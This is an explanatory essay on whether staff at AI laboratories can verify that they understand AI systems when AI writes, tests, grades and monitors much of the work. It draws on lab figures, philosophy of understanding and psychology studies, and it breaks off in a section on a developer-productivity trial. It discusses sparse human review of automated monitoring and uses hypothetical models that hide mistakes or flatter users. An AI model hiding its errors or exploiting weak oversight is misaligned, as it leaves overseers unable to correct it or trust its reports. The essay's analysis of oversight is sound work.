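# Whether people can verify that they understand AI systems when they rely on AI to build and evaluate them

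## The argument and the work it is about

The companies that develop the most capable AI models now use AI systems for much of the work of building and testing those models. Their staff still set the goals, approve the results and take responsibility for them. In 2026 three groups of researchers argued, from different starting points, that this approval may no longer have a sound basis, because people can approve work they do not understand and the usual signs of understanding no longer reveal when this happens. The strongest version of the argument is that people who rely on AI to build and evaluate AI systems cannot verify that they understand those systems.

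Suppose a researcher at such a company wants to know whether a change in training has made a new model more likely to hide its mistakes. She describes the question in a paragraph and gives it to an AI agent, a language model set up to carry out long tasks by splitting them into smaller ones, running programs and searching files or the web. The agent writes a few hundred test problems and the code to give them to the model, then runs the experiment overnight. A second model grades the transcripts. In the morning the researcher finds a two-page summary with a chart showing no increase. She asks the agent two questions about the chart, gets sensible answers and approves the result. At a meeting that week, a colleague asks why the grader counted a refusal to answer as honest. She types the question to the agent and reads out its reply, which is correct. Her colleague still can't tell whether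 she could have answered without the agent, and she may not know either.

The researcher is hypothetical, but according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current models can already write the code for such an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some human supervision. In a published case that went further, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative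 hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The hypothetical experiment is an *evaluation*: a test that developers or outsiders run on a model to find out what it can do or how it tends to behave. *Interpretability* is the study of how a model produces its behaviour, including what goes on inside it. The field exists because developers produce large models through repeated optimisation with enormous computing power, rather than writing them line by line. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards such a model as grown more than designed. He argues that researchers can identify individual mechanisms in it and still lack an explanation of the whole, much as neuroscientists can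 with a brain. Companies already use language models for part of this study too. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The two-page summary could become evidence in a safety case, which a manager may then read with the help of another summary.

### How far the assistance reaches

In this argument, *AI assistance* means using AI systems to write, run, read, summarise or judge work that a person is responsible for. The best-known figures are for writing code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield,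 2026) cites figures for the other two large American laboratories. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of new code was AI-generated and "approved by engineers", and Greg Brockman of OpenAI put the share at 80%.

The companies reported all three numbers themselves and do not count the same thing, so the order of the three means little. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The increase is a better guide to how much each engineer would have to read to know what the code does.

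Figures for research are newer and less firm than those for code. OpenAI estimates that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that rates its research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic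 says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The 26% figure deserves some caution. Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The measure of how much people delegate to Claude therefore depends partly on Claude's own judgement, which is a small example of the difficulty the argument describes.

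AI also does some of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which skilled engineers had missed. About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

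At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require anyone to understand the work. An engineer can approve a change because the tests passed and the automated reviewer raised no objection. She can also correct an agent because its result looked wrong, without knowing what produced that result.

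Some of the people doing the work describe something like this. Daniel Selsam, who has spent almost five years at OpenAI, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote another line of his, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says staff have little choice but to have one instance of the company's Astra model read the output of another, though "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". In a remark Anthropic published, one of its employees describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, says the company is at a stage of adoption where people manage agents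 by exception.

This is thin evidence for how common the experience is, because Selsam was writing to warn about AI risk in general and Anthropic chose which remarks to print. These accounts could come from a few candid people at laboratories where most colleagues still read everything. Bodkin and colleagues come closer to measuring the change, using open-source projects at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the period up to June 2026 and counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of changed code. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on changes without them. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no AI use and came from ordinary accounts, about the same share as before. Reviewers seem to have kept reviewing but written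 less about what they saw. Cleaner code could account for some of the fall, and open-source habits may differ from those inside a laboratory.

People who delegate work to AI can still read the material themselves. Johannes Lotz and Markus Wenzel, two researchers in medical imaging, used agents to search and summarise the literature for a review article and then read every work they cited. However, they had a manageable number of papers. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) warn in *Research with AI Agents* that the recorded reasoning of complex agents is usually too long for a person to review, and that a model's own explanation does not reliably reflect how it reached its output.

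### The six steps

In this argument, *understanding* a system means knowing how it works well enough to explain it, predict what it will do, find its faults and revise one's view of it. A *check of understanding* is any procedure meant to show whether a person understands the system in this sense, such as an oral exam or a test of how well they predict its behavior. An *answer key* is whatever determines which answers are right, independently of the person being tested.

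1. A person's own sense of understanding is unreliable, so it takes outside checks to show that someone understands a system.
2. Outside checks infer understanding from performance, scored against an answer key.
3. With pervasive AI assistance people can perform well without understanding, so a pass stops being evidence that they understand.
4. Removing the assistance for the test does not restore the evidence.
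5. The people who set and grade the checks rely on AI too.

Therefore people cannot verify that they understand these AI systems.

6. Safe oversight needs verified understanding, so oversight of these systems lacks its basis.

The first two steps would apply to any complicated subject, and teachers have long dealt with them. The researcher may feel that she understands her experiment, but that feeling could come from reading a clear summary, so her colleague asks her a question and compares her answer with what he knows.

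AI enters the argument at step 3, which is a claim about evidence. A pass is evidence of understanding only if people who understand pass more often than people who do not. As an illustration, suppose that 90% of those who understand a system would pass a certain test, that 30% of those who do not would also pass, and that the examiner initially thinks a candidate is 50% likely to understand. A pass raises that probability to 75%. If every candidate instead has an assistant that can answer the questions, so that 95% of both groups pass, the probability after a pass is still 50%. This is *masking*, in which assistance makes people perform well whether or not they understand, so the test cannot distinguish the two groups.

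Masking differs from *erosion*, in which relying on assistance leaves people understanding less than they otherwise would. The two probably occur together, and writers often discuss them together, but step 3 depends only on masking. Even if a researcher understands her experiment as well as ever, reading out the agent's correct reply would not show that she does.

Step 4 is the claim that taking the agent away and asking her again does not work either. That would be an *unaided test*, a check of understanding in which AI does not help produce the answers. A defender of this step might say that she could cram for the test, or that testing her without tools examines a way of working she has given up, and so reveals little about how well she understands the systems she handles with them.

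Step 5 is about the colleague who marks her answer. He can do so only if he knows the right answer. If he relied on the same agent's summary to learn how the grader treats refusals, their agreement is very weak evidence that her answer is right.

The conclusion after step 5 is that neither the researcher nor anyone else could show that she understands her experiment, though she may understand it perfectly well. According to step 6, this is a safety problem because whoever decides whether to release a model or shut it down should rely on more than an untested belief that they understand it.

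### Who holds it, and how strongly

The numbered form is a reconstruction, and none of the nearest published statements contains all six steps. The clearest precedent for step 3 is in Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Position*, a paper about people who use AI for professional work in fields from software to medicine. They argue that AI assistance, while it is available, can substitute for missing understanding and produce "the appearance of stable competence". Users still ship changes and make decisions, and the gap shows when something goes wrong and someone must work out which assumption failed. They propose a minimum threshold of understanding, below which people remain in the loop only nominally, a condition they call "empty oversight".

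Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) make a parallel point about documents in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its authors understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. That may no longer be true, because AI-generated material can look coherent with no such understanding behind it, and pressure to release quickly leaves less time for scrutiny. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also hold that nobody can make a well-justified decision to deploy or withhold a frontier AI system without sufficient understanding, which is close to step 6.

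Bodkin and colleagues apply the argument to the AI laboratories. They argue that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that requires evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building before development can continue. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity, how often people intervene in agents' work, and how much of the work AI does, but none of these figures measures what the staff understand.

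The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no check that people could devise would show that they understand AI systems, as long as they and their examiners depend on AI. This requires steps 4 and 5 to hold for every possible test and examiner. In the weak version, current practice does not verify understanding, but a better practice might. This version does not need step 4, only the first three steps and the observation that laboratories do not run, or at least do not publish, checks that could distinguish understanding from good performance with AI assistance.

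All three papers fit the weak version of the argument, since each proposes a remedy. Lin and colleagues want periodic checks without AI help, Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question developers about their own work, and Barrett and colleagues want decision makers to state what they understand in a form others can test. None of these proposals would make sense to someone who accepted step 4 without exception. Laboratories can fix the problem by testing their people differently if the weak version is right. If the strong version is right, better tests would be wasted effort, and laboratories would have to rely on AI less or base oversight on something other than verified understanding.

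## What it means to understand an AI system

The argument needs a definition of understanding that requires more than reading out a correct answer but less than a complete account of every calculation inside a model. If a correct answer were enough, the researcher at the meeting would understand her experiment, and her colleague would have no reason to doubt that she did. Requiring a complete account would mean that nobody has ever understood a large model, with or without AI assistance. Philosophers offer several definitions between these extremes, and the choice among them affects which of the six steps hold.

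### Grasp, ability and performance

Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition of understanding as a commitment to "a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information". The information must rest on fact, and the person must adjust it in response to reasons and evidence. It must also let her draw conclusions beyond the obvious, argue about the subject and perhaps act on it. By this definition, someone who has memorised twenty true statements about an experiment doesn't understand it if she can't see how they bear on one another. Neither does someone who would hold the same view of the experiment whatever the transcripts contained. Barrett and colleagues turn the definition into five things a decision maker should be able to do with a safety case: reason through it, explain it, predict how it would behave under changed conditions, challenge it and revise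 it.

Some philosophers distinguish understanding from ordinary belief by the abilities it involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Henk de Regt argues that people who grasp how things connect can do things that others can't, such as applying what they know to new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. Alison Hills calls this ability "cognitive control". In her example, a person can accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand why giving is right, the person must be able to work with that connection and draw further inferences from it.

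Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, ask what it would take for an AI system to understand something, but their main distinction applies to people too. A *model-based* account defines understanding by what a thinker has inside, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another, while an *ability-based* account defines it by what the thinker can do. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, and gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Despite LOOK-UP's higher score, it is hard to accept that it understands falling objects better, because only EQUATION can answer a question about a time missing from the table.

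Step 2 of the argument, that outside checks rely on inferring understanding from performance, holds on both accounts. If understanding is something inside a person, a test score is indirect evidence of it. If understanding is an ability, the score is only a sample of it, because the ability also covers many questions that weren't on the test. Only someone who thinks the score itself is the understanding could reject step 2, and they would have to prefer LOOK-UP.

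Linda Zagzebski's account challenges step 1 instead. She holds that understanding is transparent, meaning that someone who understands something can tell that she does. A chicken-sexer may know a chick's sex without being able to say how she knows, but it sounds wrong to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't explain any of it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, denies that understanding is transparent. De Regt argues that a person can have the feeling of understanding without actually understanding, or the reverse.

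Even if Zagzebski is right, transparency would at most let some people verify their own understanding in private. People who understand might always be able to tell that they do, while many people who don't understand are equally sure that they do. Whatever is transparent to the researcher is also inaccessible to her colleague.

### Whether the picture has to be true

Elgin's definition ties understanding to fact, but she does not require every part of a person's account to be true. Scientists explain gases with a law that assumes no long-range forces between molecules, and motion with frictionless planes that don't exist. Elgin and Angela Potochnik conclude that understanding, unlike knowledge, can include falsehoods. Others reply that such idealisations help only because of what they get right. Michael Strevens, for example, holds that the gas law works because the forces it leaves out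 make no difference to the behaviour it explains.

Barrett and colleagues adopt Elgin's side of this dispute and use her term *felicitous falsehood* for a deliberately inaccurate description that makes some real structure easier to see. Such a description has to be true enough for the decision at hand. An engineer who describes a model as "trying to please the grader" may be using one. The description could help her predict fairly well how the model's answers shift during training, but badly mislead her about what the model will do when nothing is grading it.

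The dispute makes it harder to write an answer key, because an examiner who marks every literal falsehood as a mistake would fail people who understand the system through a good simplification. The examiner has to know which simplifications are harmless for the purpose. Neither side, however, accepts that a person understands a system if their picture of it is wrong about what matters. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, note that an explanation can satisfy its recipient and still be false. Barrett and colleagues warn of "pathological coherence", where a safety case is coherent because it leaves out awkward facts or draws the boundary of the system too narrowly. A fluent summary by an AI agent could have the same fault even if nobody intended it.

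### Knowing, using and trusting

The summary is accurate and the researcher has good reason to rely on it, so she may well know that the chart shows no increase in hidden mistakes. Understanding why it shows no increase takes more than this, although philosophers disagree about how much more. Bradford Skow gives the example of someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because of acid but doesn't understand why it turned red, since he has no idea how acid does that. Grimm thinks this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. In his view, a cook who knows that onions are making her eyes water understands why they are watering, even if she knows nothing about the chemistry. Kareem Khalifa goes further and holds that understanding something is just knowing a correct explanation of it.

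These views are easier to reconcile if understanding comes in degrees, as Chen and colleagues assume. The cook understands only a little, but she doesn't need to understand more. Someone deciding whether to release a model may need to know how the cause produced the effect, because she must judge whether it would do so again in untested conditions.

People can use a system well without understanding its behaviour or the mechanism behind it. Most drivers could not explain how an engine works. A programmer can learn which requests get good code from an agent without knowing why others fail. If she can also predict what the agent will do with an unfamiliar request, she has begun to understand its behaviour, but still not its mechanism.

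Trusting a report is the hardest case to separate from understanding, because people do learn from reports. If one person tells another that the next train arrives at 4:15, the second person then knows it. Myles Burnyeat observed that understanding doesn't normally pass between people this way. A teacher who explains diabetes clearly can't count on her students to grasp it. Hills's explanation is that if understanding is an ability, describing it to someone won't transfer it, just as describing swimming won't teach someone to swim. But when a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", everyone in the room understands why he is late. Listeners seem able to gain understanding from a report when they already have the concepts needed to make sense of it.

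An agent's summary could therefore give one reader understanding and another only a fact. A researcher who has built graders might read the sentence about refusals and see at once how it affects the chart. A newcomer could believe the same sentence and repeat it correctly without seeing this. Both would be relying on the summary and both could repeat it, so neither behavior would show who understood. Barrett and colleagues allow decision makers to trust other people's grasp of parts of a case, but they distinguish this "warranted deference" from "direct grasp" and require anyone who defers to say why the trust is justified.

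### What there is to understand

"Understanding an AI system" can refer to understanding at least five things. The first is the code and design, including the model's architecture and the programs that train and test it. People can in principle read all of this, though the volume of AI-written code makes it harder. The second is the training process, meaning which data the developers used, what they rewarded and in what order. The third is what a particular experiment showed, which depends on what was compared and how the results were graded. The fourth is the model's behaviour across a range of situations, including ones nobody has tried. The fifth is the model's internals, the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

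A person can understand one aspect of an AI system without understanding another. An engineer might know every line of a training program and still be unable to explain why the model it produced flatters its users, because nobody wrote the flattery into the program. Someone with long experience of using the model might predict the flattery very accurately without ever having seen the program.

The argument is more informative about experiments, code and behaviour than about a large model's internals. People could understand experiments, code and behaviour well, and routinely did when they did the work themselves. Nobody fully understands the internals, as Pachocki's comparison with the brain implies, so it is almost trivial to conclude that people can't verify that they do.

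Emily Sullivan, whose argument Zhu and colleagues discuss, says that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of its computation, but they need evidence that the model's results describe the phenomenon. Similarly, the researcher can understand her experiment without knowing how her grading model computes its verdicts, but she needs to know whether they match what a careful person would call hiding a mistake, and what the model does with answers that fit neither category.

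Any demand for understanding must therefore say what a person should understand and how deeply. Zhu and colleagues hold that how much understanding is enough depends on the person, the object and the purpose, so a materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a technology well enough for their responsibilities while knowing different things about it. For this reason, the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose have tiers of depth. In Barrett and colleagues' Personal Understanding Statement, decision makers record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not know how an evaluation works and may need only its result. If her decision depends on an assumption she only partly understands, she should work it out, find someone whose understanding she can justifiably trust, or postpone the decision. Barrett and colleagues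 add that an inability to understand very advanced AI may itself be worth understanding, since it could be a reason to hold a system back.

### People, teams and people with assistants

Large projects have always exceeded what one person can understand. Zhu and colleagues define collective understanding as a group whose members understand different parts, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing all this as people leave and evidence changes. This definition doesn't assume that a group has a mind of its own, and having a database that contains the answer is not enough to meet it. A team could understand the researcher's experiment even if she couldn't explain the grader, provided that a colleague could and she knew to ask him. Testing only her would not show that the team understood it. A team whose members all put their questions to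 the same agent would not meet the definition, because they would have no complementary understanding to combine.

A different reply to the argument treats the person and the assistant together as the one who understands. It comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998). *The Extended Mind* argues that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind and about 300 with a button, and experiments suggested that players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. If the same rotation happened in the head, we would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call it something else because a computer does it.

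Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from mental processes to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about processes from the claim about beliefs and finds the second more contentious. Someone can accept that using a calculator is part of a person's thinking and still doubt that an address in Otto's notebook is one of his beliefs.

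Not every useful tool counts as part of the mind. Otto's notebook does because it is always at hand and he accepts what it contains without further checks, as Inga accepts her memory. Oliveira (2025) lists the criteria in Clark's later work as trustworthiness, reliability and accessibility, and proposes maintainability as a fourth for people who think with AI. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes an alternative view, *embedded cognition*, in which people rely heavily on tools but the tools are not literally parts of their minds. If that view is right, an assistant can mask what a person understands in the way step 3 describes.

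An AI assistant meets some of these conditions better than a notebook does. It is available all day and can answer questions that nobody has written down an answer to. But it composes new entries, whereas Otto wrote his own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the term "midtended" for thinking with generative AI, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and the extended processes of the older theory. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, applied the older theory to a language model instead of a person. They connected a GPT model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications and concluded that the store had not become part of the model's own cognition. This result doesn't directly concern a person using an assistant, but it shows that Clark, one of the theory's founders,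 requires more than a working connection to call something extended.

### Three engineers

Suppose the evaluation from the first example has 400 problems, each of which tempts the model to hide a mistake. Before the training change, the model hid 80 mistakes and admitted 320. Afterwards it hid 80, admitted 120 and refused to answer the other 200 problems. The grader counts refusals as honest, so the chart shows the model hiding mistakes on 20% of problems both times. Someone asks three engineers what the chart would show if the grader left refusals out, and all three correctly answer that the rate would rise from 20% to 40%.

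Nora worked this out alone. She read the grading rule, saw that the refusals had increased the total without adding any hidden mistakes, and divided 80 by 200. Piotr worked with an assistant, which found the rule and the counts and suggested two explanations for the flat line. He rejected one because it didn't fit the counts, and he can now go through the reasoning himself. Dana typed the question into the same assistant and read out the reply.

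The accounts of understanding give different verdicts on them.

| What understanding is | Nora | Piotr | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving correct answers | Understands | Understands | Understands |
| Being able to work out such answers without the assistant | Understands | Understands, if he can repeat the reasoning | Does not |
| Having a mental model of how the chart depends on the counts | Understands | Understands | Does not |
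| A linked body of information that the person revises on evidence | Understands | Understands | Does not: her view follows the assistant's |
| A capacity of the person and assistant as one thinker | Understands | Understands with the assistant | Understands with the assistant |

Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish Dana from the others. LOOK-UP fails on new questions because a table can't generalise, but Dana's assistant can. With its help, she can answer any number of questions about what would happen if things had been different, and many philosophers treat that ability as the mark of understanding. To distinguish her from Nora, an ability-based account has to specify whose ability counts and under what conditions.

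Now someone secretly replaces the assistant with one that makes mistakes. The next question is what the chart would show after the training change if the grader counted every refusal as a hidden mistake. The correct answer is 70%, since 200 refusals and 80 hidden mistakes make 280 out of 400. The new assistant answers 40%, and Dana reports that figure. Nora doesn't consult the assistant and gets 70%. Piotr sees the 40%, remembers there were 200 refusals, and knows the figure can't be right.

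The replacement separates Piotr from Dana only because his understanding lets him catch this particular error. If the faulty assistant had supplied the counts from the start and reported 100 refusals and 220 admissions, his reasoning would have been correct, but his answer of 45% would have been wrong. Nora would also have been wrong if she had taken her counts from a log that the same assistant wrote. Someone can understand how the experiment works and still give a wrong answer because they have a false belief about what happened in it.

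Luck also makes it harder to judge whether Piotr understood. Hills and Duncan Pritchard think a person can understand why a house burned down even if they just happened to consult the only honest source in a town full of misleading ones. By that reasoning, Piotr understood the first result, even though a bad assistant might have misled him about it. Grimm would be less willing to say so, because he holds that understanding is a kind of knowledge. On either view, how Piotr later does with a faulty assistant is imperfect evidence of what he understood before.

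If Dana and her assistant count as one thinker, her failure with a faulty replacement wouldn't show that she and the earlier assistant had never understood the experiment. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who once wrote the wrong street in his notebook. They conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, although he is identical to Otto from the skin inwards. Dana with a faulty assistant would likewise be a thinker who has the experiment wrong.

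This reading makes step 3 much weaker. The assistant is part of the candidate, so it no longer hides what the candidate understands, and a pass is evidence about the pair. Step 4 no longer matters, because an unaided test would examine a thinker with a piece missing, and the assisted test would already have supplied the evidence that the unaided test was meant to restore. The first two steps are unaffected, since a person with an assistant can still be wrong about how much the two of them understand, and outsiders still have to judge by performance. Step 5 becomes more serious. If Dana's examiner relies on the same assistant, some of the agreement between Dana and the examiner comes from the assistant they share.

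There are good reasons to doubt that Dana and the assistant are one thinker in Clark's sense. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a passage in which Clark describes the organism as "the core and currently the most active element" of extended thinking, but Dana only does the typing. The article also proposes that human beings can be extensions of machine cognition, which may describe her better. The requirement of ready trust is also awkward here, because the more fully people meet it, the less useful they are as a check on the assistant. Dana, who accepts whatever the assistant tells her, meets it much better than Piotr, who checks.

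Accepting the extended mind would still leave open the question about the person. Clark and Chalmers grant that the resources people carry in their own heads and bodies are "of interest in [their] own right". Those resources matter particularly for oversight when the assistant is the model under evaluation or a closely related model. The thinker who approves the release is then Dana together with the system she is supposed to judge, and if that system is wrong about itself, only what Dana understands without it could reveal the error.

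## Why a person's own sense of understanding is weak evidence

Step 1 of the argument is that a person's sense of understanding is unreliable, and that an outside check is needed to make up for this. If so, asking Dana what she understands about the experiment is not enough, and laboratories can't rely on honest staff to speak up when they don't understand something. The two parts of Step 1 need separate evidence, and psychologists have much more evidence that the sense of understanding is unreliable than that the check must come from outside.

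### Rating, explaining and rating again

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the standard experiment in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them and rated themselves again. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave another rating.

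People rated their own understanding significantly lower after trying to explain how things worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the earlier overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. For example, someone who has used zippers all her life feels that she knows how they work, but when she tries to explain them, she finds she can't say what the slider does to the teeth.

To check whether ratings fell only because writing explanations makes people modest, Rozenblit and Keil ran similar tests on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Ratings fell much less for facts and plots, and did not fall for procedures. Keil (2003) describes people's ratings in these areas as well calibrated, meaning they match what people turn out to know. Researchers have since found the illusion for mechanisms in experts as well as novices.

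One likely reason for the difference is that when people rate their knowledge of a fact, such as the capital of Hungary, they test themselves by trying to recall it. A mechanism has many layers, and knowing a few of them can feel like knowing them all. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a programmer could say she understands an agent because she knows how to get good code from it.

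Step 1 therefore concerns the kind of knowledge that people are worst at judging in themselves. Understanding an experiment or a model's behaviour means knowing how one thing causes another, which is closer to knowing how a zipper works than to knowing the name of a capital city. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants had mostly picked up their ideas about zippers by using them. A researcher who has spent a week on an experiment has had more chances to notice gaps in her knowledge, unless an agent did the parts that would have revealed them.

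### Looking things up

In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil published nine experiments on whether access to the internet adds to the illusion. Each had at least 302 participants, according to the University of Florida's *Google this* (2015). Some participants searched online for explanations, and all of them then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although what they had found didn't help with the new questions.

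Participants who had searched online might have rated themselves higher because they were counting what they could explain with a search engine. To rule this out, researchers in one experiment asked participants how active their brains would be while they answered questions. Those who had searched expected more activity, which suggests they thought the knowledge was in their own heads. General overconfidence didn't explain the higher ratings either, and the effect appeared even when the search had found nothing.

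*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the result in four experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than participants who read the same explanations without searching, so searching itself seems to raise confidence.

None of these experiments used a chatbot, so applying their findings to AI agents is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as outside information gets easier to find, and suggests that readers who trust a source's authority may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The researcher with the two-page summary could be misled in both ways, since she can ask the agent anything about the grader and its answers sound expert.

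### Scores with an AI assistant

Experiments with chatbots have mostly asked people to judge their scores. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, with ChatGPT open alongside. Participants had to send it at least one message per question, and at the end they estimated how many questions they had got right. They scored about three points more than 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study, and they overestimated their scores by about four points.

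A second experiment recruited its own group without AI and promised participants in both groups a small payment for an accurate estimate. These are the averages from the two experiments:

| Group | Score out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
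| Second experiment, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people using ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised both scores and estimates, so the error stayed the same. The university where several of the researchers work announced the results as *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which this comparison doesn't support. In the first experiment, the tendency to overestimate looked about twice as strong as in the earlier study, but the groups in the second experiment make a fairer comparison because they worked under the same conditions.

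The larger problem for step 1 is that people's estimates of their own scores are a poor guide to who did well. If everyone overestimated by four points, an employer could correct for it by subtracting four, but the correlation between estimated and actual scores among ChatGPT users was only 0.32 in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. The estimates therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. Participants' confidence in each answer was also weak evidence that the answer was right, with or without AI. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where guessing would give 50%.

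*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points to a change that these averages could hide. Without tools, a novice's essay usually reads like one, and she can judge from its quality how much she knows. With AI help, her essay may look like an expert's, so she loses that clue. If this is right, AI help can make a person's understanding hard to judge for her as well as for her colleagues.

People can misjudge their score without misjudging their understanding. Participants in the first experiment guessed afterwards that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, but it averaged 13.65. About 59% of them described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the questions and taking the answers without further inquiry. Someone who did this and thought ChatGPT was almost always right would overestimate her score by several points, but she might still know that she hadn't understood the questions.

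Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to guess what they would have scored without AI. The average guess was 11.6, about two points above what earlier participants had scored on their own. But nobody tested these participants without ChatGPT, so their guesses can't be checked directly. The average guess was also the same before and after the 20 questions, so there is no sign that working with ChatGPT inflated people's view of their own ability the way searching did in Fisher's experiments.

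People sometimes underestimate their own understanding. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people, some working with an AI assistant and some without, predicted their scores on a six-item final test. On average, every group did better than it had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 items and the group with an ordinary assistant by 0.53, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task. Step 1 requires only that self-assessment is unreliable, but the direction still matters, because an engineer who underestimates her understanding will probably ask for help, while one who overestimates it may approve something she shouldn't.

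### Speed

Professionals can also misjudge how AI affects their work, and the best-known evidence concerns how long tasks take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

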